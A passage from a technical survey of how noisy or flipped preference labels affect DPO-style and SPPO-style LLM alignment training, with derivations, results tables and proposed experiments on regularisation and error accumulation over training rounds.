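DPO's performance again falls faster as the flip rate rises. The rDPO results help to separate the effects of systematic and random label error. Because DPO's loss function is linear in its label $z$, replacing $z$ with $(z - \varepsilon)/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ makes the average label correct again. At a flip rate of 30%, a recorded win counts as 1.75 and a recorded loss as −0.75. This correction removes the systematic error but makes each label noisier. rDPO recovers most of the lost points at 10% flips, but only 5.5 of 15.5 at 30%. The remaining drop probably comes from random error that 20,000 comparisons are too few to average out.

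RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, gives less weight to labels that the partly trained policy contradicts. It reduces the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones, yet its win rate does not fall. All three methods used the same labels, so much of DPO's drop in win rate seems to come from how strongly it trains on labels that contradict the rest of what it has learned. RW-DPO also has a small lead when no labels are flipped, which could mean that the original data contain errors too.

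*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) retested ROPO on the same small model and four larger ones. ROPO beat DPO in most tests after training on the clean version of the UltraFeedback dataset. But over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won only 46.7% of comparisons with DPO on average, and 12.7% in the worst case. On the Vicuna benchmark, ROPO's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels was 55.0% when 10% of ROPO's training labels were flipped, 65.0% at 20% and 56.9% at 30%. Vicuna has only 80 prompts, which gives a standard error of more than 5 points, so the rise at 20% could easily be chance. ROPO seems to resist flipped labels on UltraFeedback, but its advantage over DPO does not carry over to every other dataset.

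### How errors from few verdicts differ from random flips

Random flips change the average label, while using few verdicts does not. If a judge prefers a response with probability $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of verdicts then flips, the average label is

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

When labels are flipped with probability $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a preference probability of 0.90 becomes 0.74, and one of 0.55 becomes 0.53. Collecting more labels at the same flip rate only makes the estimate of 0.74 more precise, so the flips act as judge error. Liang and colleagues prove that the best DPO policy also moves from the original probability $p$ to the flipped probability $p'$, a shift of $2\varepsilon\,|p - \tfrac12|$. Flips therefore weaken clear preferences most, but they do not reverse any preference when $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

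Random flips are also as likely on obvious choices as on close ones, whereas a judge goes against its usual preference mostly on near-ties, where a wrong label does less harm because the wrong winner is almost as good. The table shows this for the ten pairs in the five-response example. It counts a label as wrong if it names the response the judge prefers less often, and measures the harm by weighting each error by $2p - 1$, the favourite's chance of winning minus its rival's. The last column gives the rate of random flips that would do as much harm.

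| Labels | Wrong on A against D (0.55) | Wrong on A against E (0.90) | Wrong on average | Equally costly rate of random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 45% | 10% | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Majority of five | 41% | 1% | 19.4% | 13.5% |

Errors from having few verdicts per pair are therefore only moderately less harmful than the same number of random label flips. They do about a sixth less harm with one verdict per pair, and 30% less with a majority vote of five.

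Experiments by Gao and colleagues test this because their stochastic labeller makes exactly the errors of a Bradley-Terry judge who gives one verdict per pair. Their settings imply that at $\gamma = 1$, where the judge's preference probabilities follow directly from the gold rewards, about 21% of single verdicts on summaries and about 29% of those on dialogue are wrong. At equal error rates, they found no significant difference between stochastic errors and random flips.

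This is evidence against near-tie errors being much less harmful, but they could still be moderately less harmful. In the example, lowering the effective flip rate by 5 points would raise the win rate by less than 5 points on the flat part of the curve. On the steep part, where errors matter more, the difference between the two kinds of error almost disappears. Reaching 45% wrong labels on summaries required $\gamma = 8$, and at that setting the labeller chooses almost at random on nearly every pair.

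An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that a single hard label on a close pair can still be worse than no label at all. They discarded every pair on which the gold model's preference probability for the favourite was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the pairs, yet it consistently improved training when labels had stochastic or Gaussian errors. It did not help with random flips, which are just as common among the remaining pairs. A real developer has no gold model to filter with, so the gain is an upper estimate.

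Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with exact ties, whose labels are arbitrary. Their method discourages large gaps between responses that the policy cannot distinguish. It beat DPO trained on the same data by 8.3 points without ties and by 18.5 points with 30% ties. These margins are relative, so they don't show how much quality DPO itself lost. DPO has trouble with ties because a hard label on a tie still produces a full-strength update, and in a finite dataset those updates do not cancel completely.

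If label errors come from sampling, their main effect is that training needs more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew one Bradley-Terry verdict for each of 300,000 comparisons and kept it fixed throughout training. The verdict differed from the noiseless label in 33.6% of cases, but the scaling pattern that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. Under the theory for noisy labels, the same pattern emerges but requires more comparisons.

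Errors tied to a feature of the responses are worse than random errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on features of the pair, including some related to length. The accuracy of all the existing methods fell sharply as flips increased, and DPO was among the most sensitive. If labels flip mainly when the shorter response is better, the model learns to prefer longer responses, and more data of the same kind would strengthen that preference.

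One label per pair is not enough to tell whether an unexpected label was recorded wrongly or the judge simply preferred the other response that time, especially when the pair is close. Luo and colleagues consider an observer who knows the true preference probabilities and must decide whether a label has been flipped, when flipped and unflipped labels are equally common. The observer will be wrong at least 40% of the time on a pair with a preference probability of 0.6, and at least 5% of the time at 0.95.

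### An experiment that would isolate the effect of K

A fair test of SPPO's sensitivity would change the accuracy of the win rates and nothing else. It could work as follows.

1. For each prompt, sample two responses at random from the policy and train on both. Every version of the experiment uses the same two in the first round, so selection plays no part.
2. Sample a separate pool of opponents, and estimate each win rate from 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. Leave out the self-tie, so that the average target is the same in every version.
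3. Run each version twice, once with the judge's preference probabilities as soft labels and once with a single random verdict per opponent. This separates the noise from the choice of opponents from the noise in the verdicts.
4. Repeat every run with several seeds, and compare the trained models directly with one another on a large set of new prompts.

Nan and colleagues already use part of this design. Their method trains on two responses per prompt and compares them with four others from the current policy. But it also trains an adversary, so its results don't isolate the effect of the number of opponents.

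Noise would vary far more among these versions than between the two in SPPO's ablation. For response A in the example, the target would average 150 in every version, but its standard deviation would be 35 with 16 opponents and soft labels, 141 with one opponent and a soft label, and 477 with one opponent and a hard label.

The test set would also have to be larger. Detecting a 52% win rate between two models, at two standard errors from an even split, takes 2,500 prompts, and detecting 51% takes 10,000. Several seeds are necessary because the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points in the experiments by Luo and colleagues.

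The experiment should also run each version at SPPO's $\eta = 1000$ and again with $\eta$ tuned for that version. The runs at 1000 would show how much noise hurts SPPO as published, and the tuned runs would show how much of that harm a developer could avoid by taking smaller steps. Another version, with one opponent per response and four times as many prompts, would test whether it is better to use a fixed number of comparisons on new prompts, as the variance formulas predict.

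## Does the noise regularise training?

*Regularisation* is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The KL penalty and early stopping both regularise a policy. Noise sometimes regularises neural networks too, so noisy preference labels could in principle offset some of the harm they do. Whether this happens depends mainly on the loss function and on how often training repeats the same labels.

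### Squared-error losses

SPPO and IPO both train with a squared error. Suppose the correct target for a log-ratio $u$ is $t$, and estimation adds an error $e$ that averages zero. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u - (t+e))^2\big] = (u-t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

The noise doesn't regularise training, because it only adds a constant to the expected loss. A regulariser would have to penalise large log-ratios more than small ones. In the five-response example, hard labels from four opponents give response A an SPPO target with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 191. This noise adds about 36,500 to the expected loss at every value of the log-ratio, so the best value is still 120.

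If the network fits each noisy target instead of their average, the noise moves the policy further from where it started. The root-mean-square size of A's target is 226 with the noise and 120 without it. Hard labels have the same effect in IPO, where they give close pairs the same size targets as clear pairs.

### Flipped labels in DPO

DPO's logistic loss does respond to flipped labels. As Wills, Li and colleagues show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the ideal value of $\beta\Delta$ is the log-odds of the preference, where $\Delta$ is the difference of log-ratios. This value is infinite if the judge always prefers the same response. Now suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels flips at random. The favourite wins only $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels, so the ideal value becomes finite:

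$$\beta\Delta = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is about 2.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.85 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The flips therefore impose a loose cap. With $\beta = 0.1$, a cap of 2.2 still allows training to multiply the winner's odds against the loser by up to 3.5 billion.

The cap works only if the model averages over many similar pairs. Suppose a judge always prefers the clearer response in 100 different pairs, and ten of the labels are then flipped. A model that treats all the pairs alike is trained on 90 wins and 10 losses for clarity, and its gap settles at 2.2. A model that memorises each pair has only one label for each, so it keeps widening every gap, in the wrong direction for the ten flipped pairs. Liang and colleagues cite many studies that found 20% to 40% noise in preference data, so ordinary DPO runs already include many flipped labels, and they still overfit.

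Sampling noise from the judge adds no such cap, because it leaves the average label unchanged.

### Label noise and flat minima

Another theory concerns the training algorithm. A large network can fit the same data with many settings of its weights. Around some settings, a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, and around others it raises the loss only slightly. Researchers call the second kind flat minima and often associate them with better performance on new data.

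In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) show how label noise can favour flat minima. They study stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, and add fresh random noise to the labels at every step. The mechanism has three stages.

1. The network reaches weights that fit every true label. Without noise, every example's gradient is now zero and training stops.
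2. The noise keeps pushing the weights in random directions, so they jitter around the solution.
3. Jitter raises the loss more where the loss surface curves sharply. Averaged over many steps, this makes the weights drift towards flatter solutions.

The result is that training behaves as if it were minimising

$$L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha s^2}{b}$$

where $L$ is the training loss at weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $s^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $b$ is the batch size. For small learning rates, $R$ is a quarter of the total curvature of the loss (the trace of its matrix of second derivatives). This is compatible with the squared-error calculation above, which holds the weights fixed. The drift comes from the movement of the weights, and its strength is proportional to the learning rate.

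Blanc and colleagues had earlier proved, for squared losses, that label noise pushes the weights away from a solution if a nearby one has lower curvature. Their proof covers only movements too small to change the network's predictions. Damian and colleagues extend the result to larger movements and to classification with flipped labels.

They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, by starting from two networks that fitted the training images perfectly but did badly on new ones. One had a test accuracy of 76%, and the other had 48% because they had first trained it on random labels. Training with 20% of the labels flipped afresh at every step brought the first network up to the accuracy of ordinary training and the second to within 1 percentage point of it. Test accuracy rose as curvature fell. In these runs, label noise improved bad solutions but only matched ordinary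 training from a random start. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports a clearer gain in a simpler model, where label noise led to a much lower test loss than ordinary mini-batch training.

Preference training meets few of the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes fresh noise at every step, but a preference dataset records each label once and repeats it on every pass. Once a network fits the recorded errors, its gradient is zero and the weights stop jittering. The theory also starts from weights with almost no training loss and then runs for a very large number of steps. Preference training usually makes only one or a few passes, and DPO's loss on a hard label never reaches zero with finite weights. The classification version also assumes the same flip rate for every example, but a judge's labels are much noisier on close pairs.

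No published work seems to demonstrate the flatness effect in preference training. A simple test would compare three policies, one trained on soft labels, one on hard labels that the judge redraws on every pass, and one on hard labels drawn once and kept. The theory predicts that redrawn labels lead to flatter solutions than soft labels, and the experiment could check whether policies with flatter solutions also write better responses.

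### Label smoothing

A developer who wants DPO's targets to stay finite doesn't need to flip any labels. *Label smoothing* replaces each hard label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$. Eric Mitchell applied it to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. Writing $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss with the recorded winner first and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with the label reversed, cDPO minimises

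$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$$

The DPO loss is linear in its label, so smoothing a label gives the same average gradient as flipping it with probability $\varepsilon$. Smoothing adds no randomness, and it caps the reward margin of each pair separately, so the cap holds even if the model memorises the data.

But smoothing is a poor correction for labels that already contain flips. Suppose the favourite should always win but 40% of the labels are wrong. Its average label is 0.6, and smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ lowers that to 0.52. The flips had already reduced the ideal value of $\beta\Delta$ from infinity to 0.41, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.08.

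The rDPO correction, which Luo and colleagues included in their tests, moves the labels in the opposite direction, so that they are right on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write its loss as

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The next table shows how strongly each method raises the recorded winner relative to the loser at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The strength depends on the policy's implied preference probability, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$.

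| Implied probability that the recorded winner is better | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.090 | 0.135 |

At the start of training, when every implied probability is 0.50, the methods differ only in scale, as if they used different learning rates. Later, cDPO stops at an implied probability of 0.90 and pulls the policy back if it goes further. rDPO's push never falls below 0.125, and its loss on a single memorised label has no lower limit. Although rDPO corrects a bias, it does the opposite of regularising. It also multiplies the variance that label flips cause in the loss by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 25 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The smoothing in cDPO divides that variance by the same factor.

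Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, matching DPO trained on correct labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The low score for cDPO fits the calculation above, since smoothing further weakened a signal that the flips had already weakened. Training also used each pair fewer than two times on average, so there was little memorising for smoothing to prevent. Some of rDPO's lead may come from its larger updates.

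Smoothing did help in reinforcement learning with a separately trained reward model. With the same flip rate, the final reward was 0.78 without smoothing, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. On a real dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, cDPO again did worse than DPO, while rDPO did better than DPO, for both GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B.

### Soft labels and confidence weights

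Label smoothing treats all pairs alike. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a pair that the judge finds obvious and one that it finds almost even both get a label of 0.9. An estimate of the preference probability allows a different degree of restraint for each pair. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that the judge prefers the favourite, so that $p$ is at least 1/2. Three DPO losses use it in different ways:

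$$\text{soft label: } -p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

$$\text{geometric averaging: } -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\beta\Delta\big)$$

$$\text{confidence weighting: } -(2p-1)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Furuta and colleagues (2024) introduced geometric averaging in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* and call their method GDPO. They replace the policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser each with a weighted geometric mean of the two, which multiplies $\Delta$ by $2p-1$. The table gives the strength of the push towards the favourite for a pair with $p = 0.7$.

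| Loss | Policy implies 0.5 | Policy implies 0.7 | Policy implies 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label for the favourite | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Soft label | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Confidence weighting | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The three losses that use $p$ start with the same update, which is 40% as large as the update from a hard label. Of these, only the soft label has a finite target. Geometric averaging and confidence weighting slow training on close pairs but never stop it, so they still depend on early stopping.

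Furuta and colleagues took their soft labels from a version of PaLM 2-L, averaging the probabilities it gave each answer over both orders of the responses. They rounded these soft labels to make the hard labels. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of rounding a label such as 0.7 up to 1, and the hard labels have no sampling noise from repeated verdicts.

In experiments that trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on six preference datasets and compared its responses with PaLM 2-L's, GDPO beat DPO with hard labels on all six, by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points. DPO did worse with soft labels than with hard labels on five of the six, and by 16 points on one dataset with mostly moderate preferences.

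Furuta and colleagues attribute the poor result for soft labels to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing responses. DPO with soft labels was the best of the three at predicting the judge's choices, averaged over three test sets. But a model that always writes its most likely words uses only the peak of its distribution, and accurate preference probabilities don't guarantee that the peak is a good response. A simpler explanation is that soft labels regularised too strongly at the chosen $\beta$. Furuta and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for soft labels on most datasets, following earlier work on DPO, but tried several values for GDPO on one dataset and settled on 0.3. A smaller $\beta$ would have let the soft-label policy move further from the reference model.

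They also flipped labels on a dataset of everyday plans. In the "flipped" columns, each soft label $p$ became $1-p$ with the given probability. In the "averaged" columns, every label became its expected value under those flips. The figures are win rates against PaLM 2-L.

| Flip rate | DPO, hard labels, flipped | DPO, soft labels, flipped | DPO, soft labels, averaged | GDPO, flipped | GDPO, averaged |
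|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 73.3% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 71.9% | 81.1% | 81.8% |

This is close to a direct test of whether randomness helps, because in DPO with soft labels, flipping and averaging give the same expected gradient and only flipping adds noise. Averaging did better in five of the six comparisons across the two methods. The differences are at most 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error for 861 test prompts and one training run per setting, but they show no sign of a benefit from the noise. Flipping also did not improve any method at any flip rate.

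GDPO kept its lead over DPO throughout. But it lost 4.4 points when the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 30%, while DPO with hard labels lost 3.6, so geometric averaging didn't make training more tolerant of wrong labels. PaLM 2-L also supplied both the labels and the final judgments, which favours methods that follow its preferences closely.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) study confidence weighting in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained a small model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on 30% of a dataset's human labels. The small model then labelled the other 70%, and they trained a much larger policy on those labels, multiplying each pair's loss by $2p-1$. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's response above the starting policy's.

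With policies of 13 and 14 billion parameters, weighted labels from the small model beat unweighted human labels by about 2 points on average with DPO, 3 with IPO and 5 with rDPO. They also beat unweighted labels from an earlier method's small model, but that comparison changes both the weighting and how the small model was trained. The earlier method's labels matched human choices on about 55% of pairs, compared with 65% for the new method's.

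Another experiment isolates the effect of the weights better. With the Qwen models, weights of $2p-1$, which fall to zero for a tie, gave an average score of 72.7%, while weights of $p$, which give a tie half the weight of a certain preference, gave 69.4%. Keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs, at full weight, scored almost 4 points lower on average than weighting all of them. All the models made five passes over the data, which was ample training for hard labels on close pairs to cause harm. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that the regularising benefit comes from knowing which pairs are close, information that random flips would partly destroy.

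### Shrinking estimated win rates

For win rates, the usual deliberate restraint is a prior. A Beta prior with parameter $a$ treats a response as if it had already won $a$ comparisons and lost $a$. After $w$ wins in $n$ real comparisons, the estimated win rate is

$$\frac{w+a}{n+2a}$$

With $a = 1$, five wins out of five give 0.86 instead of 1. Setting $a = 1/2$ adds half a win and half a loss, as the earlier correction did before taking log-odds. SPPO's self-tie does the same to $K-1$ real comparisons.

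The best amount of shrinkage depends on how noisy the estimates are relative to the real differences between responses. In the five-response example, the true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.13. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the estimates, averaged over the five responses, when each is compared with four random opponents.

| Estimate | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
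| No shrinkage | 0.241 | 0.073 |
| Multiply the distance from 1/2 by 0.8, as SPPO does | 0.195 | 0.064 |
| Multiply by the best factor (0.23 for hard labels, 0.76 for soft) | 0.115 | 0.064 |
| Always answer 1/2 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

SPPO's self-tie happens to give almost ideal shrinkage for soft labels here. Hard labels need far more, equivalent to a prior of about 14 comparisons. Without shrinkage, estimates from four hard labels are less accurate than setting every win rate to 1/2. The policy can still be trained on them because their errors average out over many prompts, whereas a constant 1/2 provides no training signal.

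In SPPO, shrinking every estimate by the same factor has the same effect as using a smaller $\eta$. A prior has a separate effect when a method takes log-odds, or when some responses have more comparisons than others, because it then shrinks the least certain estimates most. A developer can choose $a$ by measuring how much win rates vary over a few hundred prompts with many comparisons each.

### The best case for useful noise

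Noise looks most useful when single verdicts are compared with a majority vote. Suppose a judge prefers detailed answers to short ones with probability 0.8, on thousands of similar pairs. With one verdict per pair, DPO's ideal value of $\beta\Delta$ is $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. If the developer instead labels each pair by majority vote, with enough verdicts that the detailed answer always wins, the ideal value is infinite. The labels are then consistent, but they no longer contain the information that the preference was moderate. A policy trained on the noisy labels could well be better, provided it doesn't memorise them.

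As with IPO, the developer could average the extra verdicts instead of taking a vote. A soft label of 0.8 has the same ideal value of 1.39 as the single verdicts, without their variance. When only one verdict per pair is available, label smoothing still gives a finite target. Training on the scores of a separate reward model, as Fisch and colleagues do, also gives a finite target, and these scores distinguish close pairs from clear ones.

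SPPO's responses lengthened less with two comparisons than with five, but the two settings were almost equally noisy, so this is weak evidence that noise limits lengthening. The drift towards flat minima is the one proposed benefit that comes from the randomness itself, so averaging the labels would remove it. But a developer could seek flat minima without label noise. Damian and colleagues note that sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the weights to keep the loss low under small changes to them, penalises curvature directly.

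## How do errors build up over repeated rounds of training?

SPPO, INPO and iterative DPO all sample new responses from the policy produced by the previous round, so an error in one round affects later ones. Errors that vary between rounds partly cancel, but a consistent error in the judge pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

### Chance errors and repeated errors

Over several rounds, the exponents in SPPO's multiplicative update add up. For two responses to the same prompt the normalisers cancel, which leaves

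$$\log\frac{\pi_{T+1}(y)}{\pi_{T+1}(y')} = \log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_1(y')} + \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat q_t(y)-\hat q_t(y')\big)$$

where $\hat q_t$ is the estimated win rate in round $t$. Suppose each estimated gap has an independent chance error with standard deviation $s$, plus an error $b$ that is the same in every round. After $T$ rounds the chance errors add up to about $\eta s\sqrt T$ and the repeated error to $\eta b T$. The table uses $\eta = 1$, $s = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$.

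| Rounds | Chance error (standard deviation) | Repeated error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

A real difference in quality also grows in proportion to $T$, so more rounds help distinguish quality from luck but not from judge error.

The formula assumes that every round judges the same responses again. SPPO uses new prompts in each round, so a chance error in judging one prompt affects later rounds only through what the network generalises from it. If 20,000 prompts all give evidence about one feature, such as length, a chance error of 0.2 per prompt averages out to about 0.0014. A judge that overrates the feature by 0.05 produces an error about 35 times as large, from the first round on.

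A KL penalty keeps both kinds of error from growing without limit. With its published settings, INPO carries over only two thirds of the log-ratio from one round to the next. The chance error then levels off at $1.34\,\eta s$ and the judge's repeated error at $3\,\eta b$, so the judge's error still builds up more relative to its size in a single round.

### Two equally good responses

Suppose a policy writes only two responses, A and B, which are equally good, and starts by writing each half the time. In each round, the judge picks the winner at random, with equal probability. If a response ties with itself, the winner's estimated win rate is 1/2 above the loser's, whatever the current mix of A and B. At $\eta = 1$, the log-odds of A against B therefore move up or down by 0.5 in each round.

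| A's wins in three rounds | Chance | A's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 82% |
| 2 | 3/8 | 62% |
| 1 | 3/8 | 38% |
| 0 | 1/8 | 18% |

A lucky run can raise the probability of response A from 50% to 62%, then 73%, then 82%. Later rounds have no tendency to reverse this, because the judge has no preference between the two responses. After 100 rounds, there is a 62% chance that one of them has more than 95% of the probability. These gains cancel across many such prompts, but the policy's responses to each prompt become less varied.

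### Exponentiating a noisy win rate

Errors in a win rate can increase a response's average weight even when the errors themselves average zero. Suppose an estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. At $\eta = 1$, the errors multiply the response's weight by 1.22 or 0.82, which average 1.02. At $\eta = 10$, the factors are 7.4 and 0.14, which average 3.8. For normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average factor is $e^{\eta^2 s^2/2}$. Before normalisation, a response with a noisy estimate gets more weight on average than an equally good one with a precise estimate.

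SPPO mostly escapes this because its loss works with logarithms and never exponentiates an estimate. But the same effect weakens the case that Wu and colleagues make for using $\eta/2$ as the log of the normaliser, which relies on $K$ going to infinity. With a missing factor of 2 restored in their derivation, the average normaliser for a coin-flipping judge and finite $K$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = e^{\eta/2}\,\cosh\!\left(\frac{\eta}{2K}\right)^{K-1}$$

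At $\eta = 1000$ and $K = 5$, the logarithm of the average is 897, not 500. Even if every comparison is a coin flip, a response wins all four of its comparisons one time in 16, and at this $\eta$ those responses account for nearly all of the average.

### What a very large η does

At $\eta = 1000$, an error of 0.1 in a win rate moves the target by 100 nats (natural-log units), or a factor of about $10^{43}$ in probability. If training reached its targets, a single round would put nearly all the probability for each prompt on whichever response happened to score best.

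Training stops long before that. Wu and colleagues planned their learning-rate schedule for 18 passes over the data but kept the model from the end of the first pass, after roughly 300 updates. The learning rate rises gradually over the first tenth of the schedule, or 1.8 passes, so the model they kept apparently never trained at the full rate of $5\times10^{-7}$.

The targets therefore act mainly as weights on the updates. If a response's true advantage (its win rate minus 1/2) is 0.1, an error of 0.1 either doubles its gradient or removes it. How far the policy moves depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps. If a round raises a response's log-ratio by 1.5 when its target was 150, the round is roughly equivalent to an exact update with $\eta = 10$, and an error of 0.1 shifts the log-ratio by about 1 instead of 100. The formulas for accumulation still apply with this smaller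 effective $\eta$.

The convergence theorem gives little guidance here. In its proof, $\eta$ is the largest absolute log-probability the starting policy gives any response, divided by $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. If the least likely response has a log-probability of −1,000, getting $\eta$ down to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds.

### Three rounds with the same judge

Wu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds with DPO and IPO, using PairRM and the same way of choosing pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The untrained model scored 17.1%, and its responses averaged 1,676 characters.

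| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

For all three methods, PairRM rated each round's model above the previous one, and in the last round it rated IPO's model above SPPO's. The AlpacaEval judge's ratings conflicted with these results. IPO's score fell by 3.7 points after the first round, nearly two standard errors, while its responses grew by more than 1,000 characters. Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long responses. This looks like over-optimisation caused by a repeated error in PairRM's judgements.

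SPPO used the same judge and improved steadily, so the loss and its settings matter as well. Its results on other benchmarks were less steady. On MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and recovered to 7.59 by the third. Wu and colleagues say they don't know why. On the six academic tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Mistral's average rose from 65.7 to 66.8 after two rounds and then fell to 66.4, while Llama 3 8B improved in every round.

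### Confident verdicts on near-identical responses

*S-SPPO* attributes a different mistake to PairRM. When two responses say nearly the same thing, the preference probability should be near 1/2, but PairRM often strongly favors one of them. SPPO then updates as strongly on that pair as on one with a real difference. How much damage accumulates depends on why PairRM favors one response over the other. The effects of arbitrary preferences would mostly cancel across prompts, while those of a consistent cue such as length would add up.

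The method, also called S-SPPO, shrinks SPPO's targets according to how similar the responses are. A small separate network turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning. The similarity $S$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, with negative values set to 0. In its general form the method replaces a response's estimated win rate with

$$\widehat P_c(y_i \succ \pi_t) = \frac12 + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} S_{ij}\Big)\Big(\widehat P(y_i \succ \pi_t) - \frac12\Big)$$

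The experiments use the similarity between the chosen winner and loser instead of the average. If A and E in the five-response example had a similarity of 0.9, A's target would shrink from 150 to 15 and E's from −230 to −23. This formula does not use the number of comparisons, whereas a prior shrinks most where there are few comparisons.

S-SPPO also adds a penalty to the loss when the policy's own internal representations of the winner and the loser are alike. The penalty is meant to keep the policy able to tell them apart once their targets are close to zero.

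The experiments follow SPPO's set-up.

| Benchmark and model | SPPO, rounds 1 to 3 | S-SPPO, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral 7B | 24.8, 26.9, 28.5 | 24.3, 28.2, 30.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 3 8B | 31.7, 35.2, 38.8 | 31.3, 37.1, 41.0 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | 7.21, 7.49, 7.59 | 7.55, 7.55, 7.66 |
| MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B | 8.01, 7.97, 7.93 | 8.03, 8.21, 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B | 18.7, 20.4, 23.3 | 21.5, 21.8, 23.9 |
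| Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B | 31.0, 30.1, 29.8 | 30.0, 30.6, 31.5 |

SPPO's score on Arena-Hard falls by 1.2 points, which the paper describes as "a severe performance collapse", but a single score on the benchmark's 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. SPPO's only other decline is 0.08 points on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions. It improves over the rounds in the remaining four rows, so the evidence that it degrades is weak.

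S-SPPO finishes ahead in all six rows. On AlpacaEval it starts slightly behind in round 1 and pulls ahead later, as one would expect if it removed an error that accumulates. The leads are small, though, and its responses are longer. For Llama after three rounds, they are 2,287 characters against 2,066.

An ablation on Llama separates the two changes. It uses a newer AlpacaEval judge, which gives higher scores throughout.

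| Shrunken targets | Penalty on similar representations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35.7% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| Yes | No | 38.4% | 43.9% | 46.2% |
| No | Yes | 37.0% | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 38.2% | 44.8% | 47.5% |

By the third round, shrinking the targets adds 1.4 points on its own, and both changes together add 2.7. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The scores in the top row also match those of the SPPO models that Wu and colleagues released, so that row is apparently not a fresh run under the same conditions. Two other embedding networks gave third-round scores of 46.9% and 47.7%, so the choice of network hardly matters. The representation penalty worked best with a moderate weight, between about 0.1 and 1. The overhead is negligible, adding about five seconds to a 66-minute round and 9% to peak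 memory in training.

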